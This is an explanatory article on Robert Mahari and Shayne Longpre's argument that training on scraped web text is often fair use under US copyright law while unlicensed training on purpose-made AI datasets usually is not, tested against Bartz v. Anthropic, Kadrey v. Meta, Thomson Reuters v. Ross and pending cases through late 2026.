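# Robert Mahari on copyright, fair use and AI training data

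## Mahari's work and the legal ideas it uses

Robert Mahari is a lawyer and computer scientist who studies how United States copyright law applies to training data for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound). He and Shayne Longpre, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, argue that training on text scraped from the web will often count as fair use, the American rule that permits some uses of a copyrighted work without the owner's consent. But they think training without permission on datasets created to train AI usually will not be fair use, because the developer uses the work for the purpose its creator intended.

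By 2023 artists and authors had begun to sue AI companies for copying their images and books without permission, in cases such as *Andersen v. Stability AI* and *Tremblay v. OpenAI*. Legal scholars were mostly asking whether fair use covered that copying. In *Discit ergo est* (Latin for "it learns, therefore it is"), Mahari and Longpre (2024) turned to a smaller and much less discussed body of material, the questions, answers, labels and ratings that people write specifically for AI models to learn from.

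### Career and writings

Mahari holds a JD-PhD from Harvard Law School and MIT. Stanford Law School's biography describes him as a non-residential fellow of CodeX, Stanford's centre for legal informatics, where he was previously associate director. He also founded Akiva AI, which builds AI tools for legal teams, and co-chairs the New York City Bar Association's subcommittee on generative AI. His field is computational law, the use of computation to study the law and improve its practice. Copyright is one part of that work, and he wrote most of his publications on it in 2023 and 2024, while still a student.

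Mahari wrote nearly all of this work with others, who share its position. An early article by Ziv Epstein, Mahari and Jessica Fjeld, published in Fortune in June 2023, covered AI image services and the legal difficulties facing artists who want payment. The main argument starts four months later in *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an audit in which volunteers from law and machine learning traced the sources, creators and licences of 1,858 datasets. A legal discussion near the end contains the first version of the claim about purpose-made data. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the peer-reviewed version of the paper, *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI*, in 2024.

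On 1 November 2023, Mahari, Longpre and colleagues (2023) set out the legal argument separately in *Comment to U.S Copyright Office on Data Provenance and Copyright*, written with Lisette Donewald, Alan Polozov, Alex "Sandy" Pentland and Ari Lipsitz. The comment responded to the US Copyright Office's request on 30 August for public views on AI and copyright (Dincer, Schultz and Buschek, *Comments of the Knowing Machines Research Project*). The Office received more than 10,000 submissions, according to the Center for Art Law (2025).

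*Discit ergo est*, by Mahari and Longpre alone, followed in the Winter 2024 issue of the *Network Law Review*, as part of a symposium on generative AI. It condenses the comment and adds a discussion of datasets with several layers of authorship, which makes it the fullest statement of the position for a general legal reader. Later in 2024, Longpre, Mahari and six others published *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken*, a position paper for ICML, a large machine-learning conference. Most of it is about record-keeping, with one short subsection on copyright.

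In January 2025 the Oxford Business Law Blog published Mahari and Longpre's summary of *Discit ergo est*, which appears to be Mahari's latest text on copyright. He has since co-authored further audits of training data, including *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2025), but these are empirical studies. The first district-court rulings on whether fair use covers the training of language models came only in June 2025, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Everything Mahari and Longpre wrote about how judges would treat training data was therefore a forecast, and they worded it as one, writing that they "expect" courts to rule a certain way or that a defence is "less likely" to succeed.

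Longpre is the first author of *The Flan Collection*, a large set of finetuning datasets and one of the 44 collections in the audit, so he is among the people whose rights the argument would strengthen. The texts also combine the forecast about courts with a recommendation, and a reader can accept either without the other. The recommendation is that licences on purpose-made datasets should be enforceable, since that would protect researchers who share data openly.

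### Copyright, licences and fair use

Copyright automatically gives the author of a text, picture or piece of music the exclusive right to copy, distribute and adapt it. It protects the way an author expresses something but not the facts themselves, so anyone may repeat that gravity makes rain fall, but not copy out a meteorologist's chapter on the subject. Copyright becomes relevant to AI development before training begins, because a developer or researcher who scrapes a web page makes a digital copy of it.

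A licence is a copyright owner's permission for other people to do some of what copyright reserves to the owner. Many licences are standard forms that owners attach to work they publish online, such as Creative Commons for creative work or MIT and Apache for software. For the audit, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues sorted licences by three conditions that matter to someone training a model: whether commercial use is allowed, whether the user must credit the source, and whether adaptations must carry the same licence (a "share-alike" clause).

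A developer who wants to train on protected material therefore needs either a licence that covers the use or a defence such as fair use. If the use is fair, copyright law does not require the developer to follow the licence, although a contract between the parties may still do so. Otherwise, the developer may do only what the licence allows, so the scope of fair use also determines how much a dataset's licence matters.

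Section 107 of the US Copyright Act sets out the defence. Mahari and Longpre trace it to judges' wish for some flexibility where a rigid reading of the law, in the words of a 1980 appeals court, "would stifle the very creativity which that law is designed to foster". The statute gives criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship and research as typical purposes, and tells courts to consider four factors:

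1. the purpose and character of the use, meaning what the user does with the work and why;
2. the kind of work it is, for instance factual or imaginative;
3. how much of the work the user takes, and how important that part is to the whole;
4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

When a newspaper critic quotes six lines of a new 300-page novel in a review, the first fair use factor favours the critic, who is using the lines to judge the book rather than to tell a story. The second favours the novelist, because the law protects imaginative works more strongly than factual ones. The third favours the critic, because six lines are a very small part of the novel. The fourth does too, because nobody will read the review in place of the novel. A harsh review may reduce sales, but this factor counts only the harm caused by substitution. If the newspaper instead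 printed the first four chapters as weekend reading, a court would probably reject a fair use defence. The newspaper would be using a good deal of the text for the same purpose as the novelist, and running extracts without buying the right to do so, which publishers sell.

Judges balance the fair use factors according to the circumstances, as the Supreme Court repeated in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), so the weight of each factor varies from case to case. Mahari and his co-authors rely most on the first and the fourth. Longpre and colleagues spell out these two in their one-sentence definition of fair use for machine-learning readers, as a purpose distant from the original one and minimal impact on the original's market.

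Lawyers call a use "transformative" when its purpose or character differs from that of the original work, and a transformative use is more likely to be fair. Mahari and Longpre also write of works being transformed into model weights, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. This describes what happens to the text during training, rather than the purpose of the use. A use could therefore be transformative in one sense but not the other. For example, a developer who trains a model on a dataset made for training turns the data into weights but still uses it for its original purpose.

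### Pretraining data and curated datasets

The first stage of training a language model, pretraining, uses enormous quantities of text, mostly scraped from blogs, news sites, forums and encyclopedias and changed very little. The model learns grammar, the meanings of words and many facts from this text. Much of it comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that the archive does not filter for copyright status. Whoever compiles such a collection has at most a "thin" copyright in the compilation, which only near-verbatim copying infringes. The more important copyrights are in the pages themselves and belong to the people who wrote them.

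Finetuning comes afterwards, uses much less data, and shapes how the model responds. It mostly uses what Mahari and Longpre call curated datasets, which people wrote, labelled or annotated in order to train AI. They describe several kinds. Domain-specific data trains a model to handle a field such as law or finance, including the form that answers in that field should take. Instruction data pairs a wide range of tasks with instructions, so that the model can respond to whatever a user asks. Alignment data, which often records which of several answers people prefer, pushes the model towards a polite and professional tone.

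The Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD, is a good example. Its makers took paragraphs from a little over 500 Wikipedia articles and paid online workers to write more than 100,000 questions that the paragraphs answer. For a paragraph that defines precipitation as water that falls under gravity, a worker wrote a question about what causes precipitation to fall, and the answer is gravity. Wikipedia's contributors wrote the paragraphs to inform readers, while the questions were written only to train a machine. Two groups of people can therefore have rights in one dataset, and Mahari and Longpre concede that most datasets have a similar history, with several rounds of scraping, annotation and compilation by different people.

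The 2023 texts use "unsupervised" for what the later texts call pretraining data, and "supervised" for what they call curated datasets. In their comment to the Copyright Office, Mahari and colleagues define supervised datasets as those containing data created for the "sole purpose" of training machine-learning models. This definition includes purpose, which the first fair use factor also concerns, so anyone who accepts it is already a good part of the way to the conclusion. Much of the remaining difficulty is deciding which real datasets, or which parts of them, fit the definition.

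To show what each kind of data contributes, Mahari and Longpre gave ChatGPT the prompt "Teach an elementary school student about the doctrine of Champerty". Champerty is an old legal term for an outsider paying for someone else's lawsuit in return for a share of the winnings. They attribute what the model knows about champerty to pretraining, and perhaps also to finetuning on legal texts. They attribute the form of its reply, a friendly, conversational explanation that a young pupil can follow, to instruction finetuning and alignment.

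This example is an illustration, not an experiment. OpenAI does not disclose what it trained ChatGPT on, so the authors reason from how such models are generally built and hedge about legal finetuning. They did not test whether removing a dataset changed the answer. The general pattern does not depend on this one example, however. They also cite research in which a very small set of examples was enough for finetuning: LIMA, one of the collections in the audit, holds only about 1,000 dialogues. By contrast, a developer who dropped any particular thousand web pages from pretraining would be unlikely to notice a difference.

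The different roles of scraped text and curated datasets in training matter for the law in two ways. First, if a model learns mainly facts and general patterns of language from scraped text, it takes material that copyright mostly doesn't protect. Developers use curated datasets to teach the model how to answer, so what it imitates is closer to expression, which copyright does protect. Second, developers get a large part of a chatbot's usefulness from a small amount of purpose-made writing, which gives the creators of that writing something to sell.

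### Why the analysis stops at US law

Mahari and Longpre consider only United States law. They reason that many of the leading generative AI companies are based in the country, so any infringement would probably take place there and owners would probably challenge it under American law. They name OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Stability AI, though the last two also have headquarters abroad.

Later litigation partly supports this reasoning. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that when the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in Britain, its main claim about training largely fell away because it could not show that the training had happened in the United Kingdom. Where a company trains its model can decide which country's copyright law governs the training. But a company's home country doesn't reliably show where it trains its models, and the 2023 audit is more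 cautious about this than *Discit ergo est*. People may scrape data in one country and annotate it in a second, while a developer downloads it in a third and offers the finished model everywhere. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to say which rules then apply.

The answers could well differ outside the United States. The European Union has no fair use rule, but it has a specific exception for text and data mining, subject to conditions such as lawful access to the material. It also gives database makers a separate right that American law lacks. Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 has its own provisions. A court applying European law would not start by asking how far the purpose of training differs from that of the original work, and Mahari and Longpre's distinction between scraped and purpose-made data depends mostly on that question.

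## Training on scraped web data

Mahari and Longpre's forecast about scraped text covers only the training of models. On their account, infringement can also occur when someone copies works into a dataset or uses a trained model to generate output. They leave out the copying because many developers, especially start-ups and smaller companies, rely on other people to do the scraping. They leave out the output because whether it infringes probably has to be worked out case by case.

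### The conditions for fair use

They expect training on scraped data to be fair as long as:

- training significantly transforms the works, by turning them into model weights;
- the model retains little of the text;
- the developer aims to extract general insights from the data;
- the training has a negligible effect on the market for the original works.

They argue that people write blog posts, news articles and encyclopedia entries for other people to read, a very different purpose from training a model. They also argue that, since nobody wrote these works to train AI, using them for training should do little to reduce their sales.

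Mahari and Longpre also have two reservations. Models appear to retain significant excerpts of their pretraining data, and researchers were still working on ways to limit this. People may also use a trained model to produce outputs that compete with particular works in the training data, which may infringe the creators' rights. Both concerns are largely about output, a stage Mahari and Longpre had set aside, so their forecast about training depends partly on what a model later produces.

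### Two rulings from June 2025

The first two rulings on training language models came from the same federal court in California, two days apart. Both concerned books, most of them pirated, rather than web pages. About two-thirds of the training data for Meta's first two Llama models came from Common Crawl, but the authors who sued Meta complained only about their books. The cases therefore test the forecast indirectly. In some ways they are a hard test, since books are long, carefully written and sold for money, while a lot of web text is none of these.

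In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the company behind the chatbot Claude. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books from three online collections. It later spent many millions of dollars on print books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. It kept the pirated and scanned books in a central library, which it planned to store "forever", and picked from it the books it thought best for training. Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held in his *Order on Fair Use* (2025) that training on the books was fair use, and that scanning the purchased books was too, because each digital copy replaced a paper one. But he held that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library out of pirated copies.

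In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), thirteen authors, mostly well-known fiction writers, sued Meta over Llama. Meta had first tried to license books, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. But the rights to license books for AI training generally belonged to individual authors rather than publishers, and no organisation licensed those rights collectively. In spring 2023, after staff took the question to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on books from Library Genesis, a "shadow library" that offers free downloads regardless of copyright. It later downloaded a second, larger compilation, which left it with at least 666 copies of the plaintiffs' books. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that Meta's training on those books was fair use. But he wrote that training on protected works without permission would probably be illegal in most cases, and that these authors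 had lost because they made the wrong arguments.

### Purpose and what the model learns

Both judges agreed with Mahari and Longpre that training has a very different purpose from the original works. Alsup called training "spectacularly" transformative. Chhabria pointed out that people read the plaintiffs' books for entertainment or education, whereas Meta copied them to build a tool that can edit an email, translate a passage or write code.

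Neither judge relied on the fact that training converts text into weights. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* argued that the trained models contained compressed copies of their books, and Alsup assumed they were right but still found the use transformative. This helps Mahari and Longpre's argument, because if converting text into weights were enough to make a use transformative, training on purpose-made datasets would be transformative too.

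Their claim about general insights found less support in court. Meta argued that it had copied the books only to reach their "functional elements", and cited cases in which video game companies copied a console's code to learn how to make compatible games. Chhabria rejected the comparison, reasoning that a model learns from word order, word choice and syntax, which are how authors express their ideas. He contrasted Llama with Google Books, a search tool that would work just as well if the books in it were gibberish. Alsup likewise accepted that Anthropic had chosen the authors' books for the quality of their writing.

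In both cases the developer won on training anyway. Alsup thought a person could lawfully memorise the modern classics and write in a blend of their styles, and he saw no reason to treat a model differently. Chhabria counted the books' expressive nature in the authors' favour under the second fair use factor, but said this factor rarely matters much. So a developer may not need to show that its model learns only unprotected facts and patterns. The rulings also give little support to Mahari and Longpre's view that a model mostly learns such facts and patterns from pretraining data.

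### Memorised text

Mahari and Longpre made limited retention a condition of fair use, but the judges were more concerned with what users could get out of the model. For the purposes of his ruling, Alsup accepted that Anthropic's models had memorised the plaintiffs' books almost word for word and could reproduce them on request. He focused instead on the filtering software that Anthropic had placed between the models and their users. The plaintiffs did not claim that any infringing copy had reached the public. If one had, Alsup wrote, this "would be a different case".

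In *Kadrey*, expert witnesses on both sides tested how much text they could extract from Meta's Llama models, which Meta had trained not to recite copyrighted material. Using prompts designed to make a model repeat its training data, Meta's expert never got more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the plaintiffs' books. The plaintiffs' expert got 50 words and marks from the worst-performing Llama model in 60% of tests, but conceded that the model could not reproduce any significant percentage of a book. Chhabria noted that Google Books let users see scattered snippets totaling up to 16% of a book, and an appeals court still found no significant harm to authors.

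On this approach, training can still be fair use even if the model has memorised a great deal, provided the developer keeps the memorised text from users. That is easier for a company that runs its own chatbot than for one that publishes its model's weights, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the company's filters. Meta publishes Llama's weights, but it had built safeguards into the model through further training. A developer that published a model without such safeguards could not rely on either ruling with much confidence.

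### Harm to the market

The judges disagreed most about competition from AI-generated work. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* argued that training would lead to an explosion of works competing with their own. Alsup assumed it would, but compared their complaint to objecting to "training schoolchildren to write well". He wrote that copyright law does not protect authors against competition.

Chhabria called this an "inapt analogy" because a single person with a language model can produce countless competing works, in a tiny fraction of the time and with far less creativity than a human author needs. He considered the effect on the market the most important of the four factors, and he identified three kinds of harm that an author might allege. A model might reproduce the author's text. Unlicensed training might deprive the author of licence fees, though he and Alsup both refused to count that loss.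 Finally, a model might cause market dilution by filling the market with works on similar subjects or in the same genre, which take sales from the originals without copying them.

He expected dilution to affect some works much more than others. People who want an Agatha Christie novel will still buy one, but large numbers of machine-written mysteries could stop the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed. He thought gardening guides, typical romance novels and news articles were especially vulnerable.

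The plaintiffs did not mention dilution in their complaint, and their evidence for it was an expert report's brief passage about AI-generated books appearing on Amazon. Meta's expert testified that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on sales of the plaintiffs' books. Chhabria said evidence was missing on whether Llama could write such books, whether they would compete with the plaintiffs' books, how many sales they would take, and how much of the harm came from training on copyrighted books in particular. The last may be the hardest to prove because it requires a comparison with a similar model trained without copyrighted books, which may not exist.

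The US Copyright Office had taken a similar view some weeks earlier, in its May 2025 report on generative AI training. It concluded that some training uses may be fair and others may not, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*. But the Office accepted market dilution as a harm that courts could consider, while acknowledging that this was uncharted territory.

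Mass Law Blog objects that the theory, as it appears in *Kadrey*, has no counterpart in the copyright statute or in earlier cases. The point about earlier cases is largely fair, though Chhabria answered that those cases involved a single competing work or a search tool, and that no earlier technology could produce millions of competing works. The objection about the statute is weaker, because the statute refers to the "effect of the use upon the potential market" and does not say that the competing works must infringe.

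The Authors Guild (2025), which represents writers, welcomed Chhabria's account of market harm and said Meta had won "only on technical grounds". That understates the problem for the plaintiffs, who had no real evidence on the factor Chhabria considered most important. His remarks about other cases were also not necessary to the result, since Meta won, and other judges are free to disagree with them.

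Mahari and Longpre's forecast looks sound if courts follow Alsup on dilution. If courts follow Chhabria, training a commercial model will often fail the forecast's market condition, even when it meets the others. The forecast would then be least reliable for news articles, which are a substantial part of scraped web data, and more reliable for material such as old forum posts, which few people would pay to read.

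### How the developer obtained the copy

Mahari and Longpre had set aside the question of how a developer acquires its data, but it turned out to be decisive in *Bartz*. Anthropic argued that it had downloaded the pirated books to train models, so the fairness of the training should cover the downloads. Alsup disagreed. Anthropic had kept the books even after deciding never to train on them, so he treated the library as a separate use that replaced copies the company could have bought. All four fair use factors counted against that use. He also doubted that a later fair use could ever excuse pirating a book available for purchase, though he did not need to decide the case on that basis.

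Chhabria took the opposite approach and judged Meta's downloads by their ultimate purpose. He gave the example of a researcher who downloads books from a shadow library to write an article about shadow libraries, which he thought would almost certainly be fair use. Since Meta downloaded the books for training, which he found transformative, he considered the downloading transformative too. Piracy could still matter if it helped the shadow libraries, for instance by bringing them advertising revenue, but the plaintiffs had no evidence of this. He left open a separate claim that Meta had shared pirated books with others while downloading them.

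These cases expose a gap in Mahari and Longpre's reason for leaving out acquisition. Anthropic and Meta both used Books3, a collection of pirated books compiled by someone else. A developer that relies on other people's scraping still makes its own copy when it downloads the result, and may have to defend that copy separately. Alsup's reasoning doesn't apply as directly to the open web, however, because a person who publishes a free web page invites anyone to read it, so a scraper has not avoided paying for a copy as Anthropic did. Paywalled pages and sites that disallow crawling are harder cases.

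Alsup had scheduled a trial for December 2025 on how much Anthropic owed for the pirated books, with potential damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. Judge Araceli Martinez-Olguin gave final approval on 20 July 2026 and rejected complaints that the sum was too small, according to The Korea Times' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). The settlement is the largest known in a US copyright case, even though the court had ruled that the training itself was fair use. Hogan Lovells' *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC* notes that it resolves only Anthropic's past liability for pirated works.

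Anthropic said after the approval that Alsup's ruling on training "remains the law today". That overstates the ruling's authority, because a district judge's decision does not bind other courts. The settlement also made it unlikely that a higher court would review the ruling. Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* describes one appeal, which is about lawyers' fees. But some authors and publishers opted out of the settlement, and their separate lawsuits against Anthropic were still going on in July.

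### The position in December 2026

The two June 2025 decisions still appear to be the only US rulings on whether fair use covers training generative models. In July 2026 Jorge Contreras, a law professor at the University of Utah, listed only one other fair use decision on AI training, *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, which concerned a legal search tool that did not generate text. Contreras (2026) also noted that the fair use ruling in *Kadrey* had not been appealed early and that a trial was due on other issues. In September an appeals court rejected fair use in *Ross* (Madigan, 2026, *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*). *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that, by 5 November, US courts had still not settled whether AI training is fair use in general.

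The closest test of Mahari and Longpre's forecast is *In re OpenAI*, a group of cases before Judge Sidney Stein in New York. The plaintiffs include The New York Times, and Chhabria thought journalism was among the kinds of work most exposed to dilution. OpenAI and its co-defendants have asked Stein to rule in their favour without a trial. The Copyright Alliance (2026), a rightsholders' group, opposes them in an October brief, arguing that training is not transformative and that knowingly using pirated sources should weigh heavily against fair use. It also urges Stein not to rely on *Bartz* or *Kadrey*. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), by the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, argues that training is fair use and describes the litigation as the most important opportunity yet to resolve the question.

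In a second case, in California, music publishers say that Anthropic infringed copyright in the lyrics of 499 songs both by training Claude on them and through Claude's responses. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* made no such allegation about outputs. In March 2026 the publishers asked Judge Lee to rule that neither use was fair, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Anthropic replied in April that the training was fair use and that its users, not the company, cause any lyrics to appear in Claude's responses, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026).

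At a hearing in October, Lee seemed open to Anthropic's defence and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At a later hearing that month, she called the company's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about which kinds of output were in dispute, as Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports. In November, a California judge dismissed publishers' claims against Anthropic over more than 20,000 other songs, but the publishers may amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

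## Training on datasets made for AI

Developers who train on books or scraped web pages can at least point to a new purpose, but Mahari and colleagues argue that those who train on curated datasets cannot. In their comment to the Copyright Office, they call this use of a dataset "identical to its original purpose".

The argument of the comment and of *Discit ergo est* has four premises:

1. Dataset creators own copyright in what they add, such as questions and annotations.
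2. They make this material to train AI, so a developer who trains on it is not making a transformative use.
3. A market for training data exists, and developers who use datasets without permission harm it.
4. Models learn expressive patterns from curated datasets, and not only facts.

They therefore argue that a developer without a licence is unlikely to succeed with a fair use defence. This argument depends on the premise that dataset creators own copyright in their datasets, because otherwise the developer would need no defence.

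### What dataset creators own

Copyright protects only original material, and the leading case on what this means is *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991). Rural, a small telephone company in Kansas, published a directory of its customers. When Rural refused to license its listings to Feist, which published directories for larger areas, Feist copied more than 1,300 of them. The Supreme Court held that names, towns and telephone numbers are facts, and that putting them in alphabetical order takes no creativity. The work of collecting them did not earn Rural a copyright. A compiler who shows a little creativity in selecting or arranging facts gets only a thin copyright, which does not cover the facts.

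Mahari and Longpre cite *Feist* when they discuss scraped collections. They think the creators of curated datasets have a stronger claim, because these creators "go to great lengths" to add annotations and labels. But under *Feist*, effort alone is not enough for copyright; the annotations need some original expression, and datasets vary a lot in how much they contain. A doctor's 300-word model answer to a medical question is almost certainly protected, but marking a film review as "positive" or picking a date out of a paragraph probably doesn't produce a protected work. The Copyright Office does not register single words and short phrases.

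A collection of such labels may still qualify as a compilation, since somebody chose the reviews and perhaps devised the categories. The thin copyright in a compilation can still be useful to dataset creators. Mahari and Longpre cite a 2018 appeals court decision, *Experian v. Nationwide*, in which a company that compiled consumer data had to show "substantial verbatim copying". A developer who downloads a whole dataset makes a verbatim copy of it. Mahari and Longpre leave open whether training changes a scraped collection so much that the developer no longer infringes the compiler's thin copyright. If it does, they write, the licences on such collections may be largely unenforceable against developers.

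### Training as the original purpose

Mahari and Longpre rely on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* for the claim about purpose. In 1984 *Vanity Fair* paid the photographer Lynn Goldsmith for one-time use of her portrait of the musician Prince as the basis for an illustration by Andy Warhol. Warhol made 15 other works from the photograph. When Prince died in 2016, Warhol's foundation licensed one of them, an orange silkscreen, for the cover of a commemorative magazine. The foundation received $10,000 and Goldsmith received nothing.

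The foundation argued that the silkscreen was transformative because Warhol had given the photograph a new meaning. The Supreme Court held in 2023 that the first fair use factor favoured Goldsmith. Both pictures were portraits of Prince that magazines could use to illustrate stories about him, so licensing the silkscreen served substantially the same purpose as licensing the photograph. When a commercial use has a purpose this close to the original's, the user needs some other justification for copying.

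The Warhol ruling helps dataset creators because it makes the physical change to a work less important. Warhol visibly altered the photograph, but his foundation still lost. By the same reasoning, a developer could not defend its use of a curated dataset just by arguing that training converts the examples into weights.

A developer could instead dispute how the court describes the purpose. Suppose a university group publishes a set of questions and answers for other researchers studying reading comprehension, and a company uses it to build a commercial assistant. Both uses could be described broadly as training AI, or more narrowly as advancing science in the researchers' case and making a product in the company's. The broad description seems fairer here, since the creators designed the data to teach models to answer questions, and the company uses it for exactly that. Under *Warhol*, the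 company's commercial aim would also count against the company.

The argument is weaker against an academic who trains on the same data without permission. Section 107 lists research among the typical purposes of fair use, and a court has less reason to require a separate justification from an academic who sells nothing. The argument also fits poorly with datasets made to test models rather than train them. A developer who trained on a test set would spoil it as a test, but would not be using it as its creators intended.

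### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, two courts considered material that looks much like the annotations in a curated dataset. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short statements of the points of law in a judge's opinion. Each headnote links to the passage it describes. The editors try to stay within 800 characters and generally follow the court's language, but each headnote must make sense to someone who has not read the opinion.

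Three computer science students at the University of Toronto founded Ross to build a search engine that could answer legal questions in plain language. Montgomery-Reeves's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026) describes how they trained it. Ross hired a company, LegalEase, to write about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from judges' opinions. The writers labelled each passage great, good, topical or irrelevant. They used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions, and the "great" passage was usually the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross then made the memos machine-readable and trained its system on them.

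Ross's finished search engine showed users passages from about ten million public judicial opinions. It generated no text and never displayed a headnote. But Ross advertised it as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms switched.

Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020. Judge Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting in the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, at first left most of the case to a jury. He was unsure whether Thomson Reuters intended to license its headnotes for AI training and whether Ross really competed with Westlaw, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. On 11 February 2025 he changed his mind and ruled for Thomson Reuters on 2,243 headnotes. For each of these, the question in the memo was so close to the headnote, and so unlike the court opinion, that he thought no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. The ruling was the first by a US court on whether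 fair use covered AI training, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*.

Bibas found the headnotes original. He compared a judge's opinion to a block of marble, and the editor to a sculptor who decides what to cut away. On fair use, he held that Ross's use was commercial and not transformative, because Ross had used the headnotes to build a competing research tool. The nature of the headnotes and the amount that Ross made available to the public favoured Ross. But the effect on the market, which Bibas considered the most important factor, favoured Thomson Reuters, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) reports.

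Ross appealed to the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, where three judges affirmed the ruling on 29 September 2026. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves wrote that the dispute was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The panel thought the editors showed the minimal "creative spark" that copyright requires when they chose which legal point to cover, which facts to include and how to put them briefly. It accepted that Ross's use was arguably slightly different from Westlaw's because training was an intermediate step, but found the use "minimally transformative at best", according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026).

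Critics of the ruling mostly object to its finding on originality. They rely on the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect an expression if there are very few ways to express the idea. Otherwise, whoever expressed the idea first would effectively own it. In the *Brief of Amici Curiae Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms* (2025), companies supporting Ross argued that individual headnotes merge with the law they state. Dave Hansen makes a similar criticism of the appeal ruling in Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026).

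The criticism has some force, since an editor who must state a legal rule accurately in a sentence or two has limited room to vary the wording. It applies even more strongly to a lot of training data, such as questions in a dataset, because there are few ways to ask what causes precipitation to fall. *Ross* therefore supports copyright in annotations that require editorial judgment, but provides much weaker support for copyright in a set of one-word labels. LegalEase's ratings, from "great" to "irrelevant", would be hard to protect individually.

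The ruling supports Mahari and Longpre's conclusion about purpose, but for a different reason. Thomson Reuters used headnotes to train its own AI search function, but its editors wrote them for lawyers. The panel found the purposes highly similar because Westlaw and Ross both helped lawyers find relevant law. The creator of a curated dataset will often have no AI product that competes with the developer's, and would then have to rely on the purpose of the dataset itself. That argument may well be stronger, because training is both what the dataset was made for and what the developer uses it for, but neither court in *Ross* had to consider it.

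The panel stressed that Ross's search engine was not generative, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, which adds that copyright lawyers expect plaintiffs to test the ruling's reach almost immediately. Matthew Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, described Ross's technology as "a decidedly niche application". The difference between generative and non-generative AI matters a great deal to novelists, because a chatbot that drafts emails has little in common with a novel. It should matter less to people who write sample dialogues for chatbots, since they write them for generative models.

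The case may not be over. In October Ross asked for an extension until 3 November to seek a rehearing by the full court, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026). It has since argued to the full court that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", as Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reports. Unless the full court or the Supreme Court intervenes, the ruling binds trial judges in the Third Circuit but not in New York or California, where most of the large generative AI cases are.

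### Lost licence fees

Mahari and Longpre describe the market for AI training data as "vibrant" and argue that unpaid use undermines it. The usual objection is that counting lost licence fees as harm is circular, because a developer owes a fee only if its use is not fair. If those fees counted, the copyright owner would win the fourth fair use factor, market harm, in every case, because every defendant who claims fair use has used something without paying for it.

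Alsup accepted in *Bartz* that a market for licensing books as training data might develop, but wrote that the Copyright Act did not entitle authors to exploit it. In *Kadrey*, Chhabria relied on the circularity objection and held that courts should not count lost fees for licensing a work for a *transformative* purpose, even though Meta had tried to buy such licences. Bibas took the opposite view in *Ross*. Ballard Spahr quotes him as writing that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough", whether or not Thomson Reuters had used the headnotes to train its own tools.

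These rulings conflict less than they seem to, because Alsup and Chhabria refused to count the fees after finding that training was transformative, whereas Bibas counted them after finding that it was not. On appeal, Thomson Reuters argued that Ross had harmed both Westlaw subscriptions and an emerging market for training licences, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*. Montgomery-Reeves summarised the panel's reasons at the start of her opinion, mentioning Ross's highly similar purpose and its aim of competing directly with Westlaw, but not lost training fees.

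The circularity objection is much weaker when training is the work's original market. Novelists sell books to readers, and training fees became an extra source of income only when developers wanted novels, but a company that sells annotated dialogues to AI developers may have no other customers. If a developer takes the dialogues without paying, the company loses an ordinary sale, much as a publisher does when someone pirates a novel. Courts already count that kind of loss, and even Alsup counted it against Anthropic that its pirated library replaced books it could have bought.

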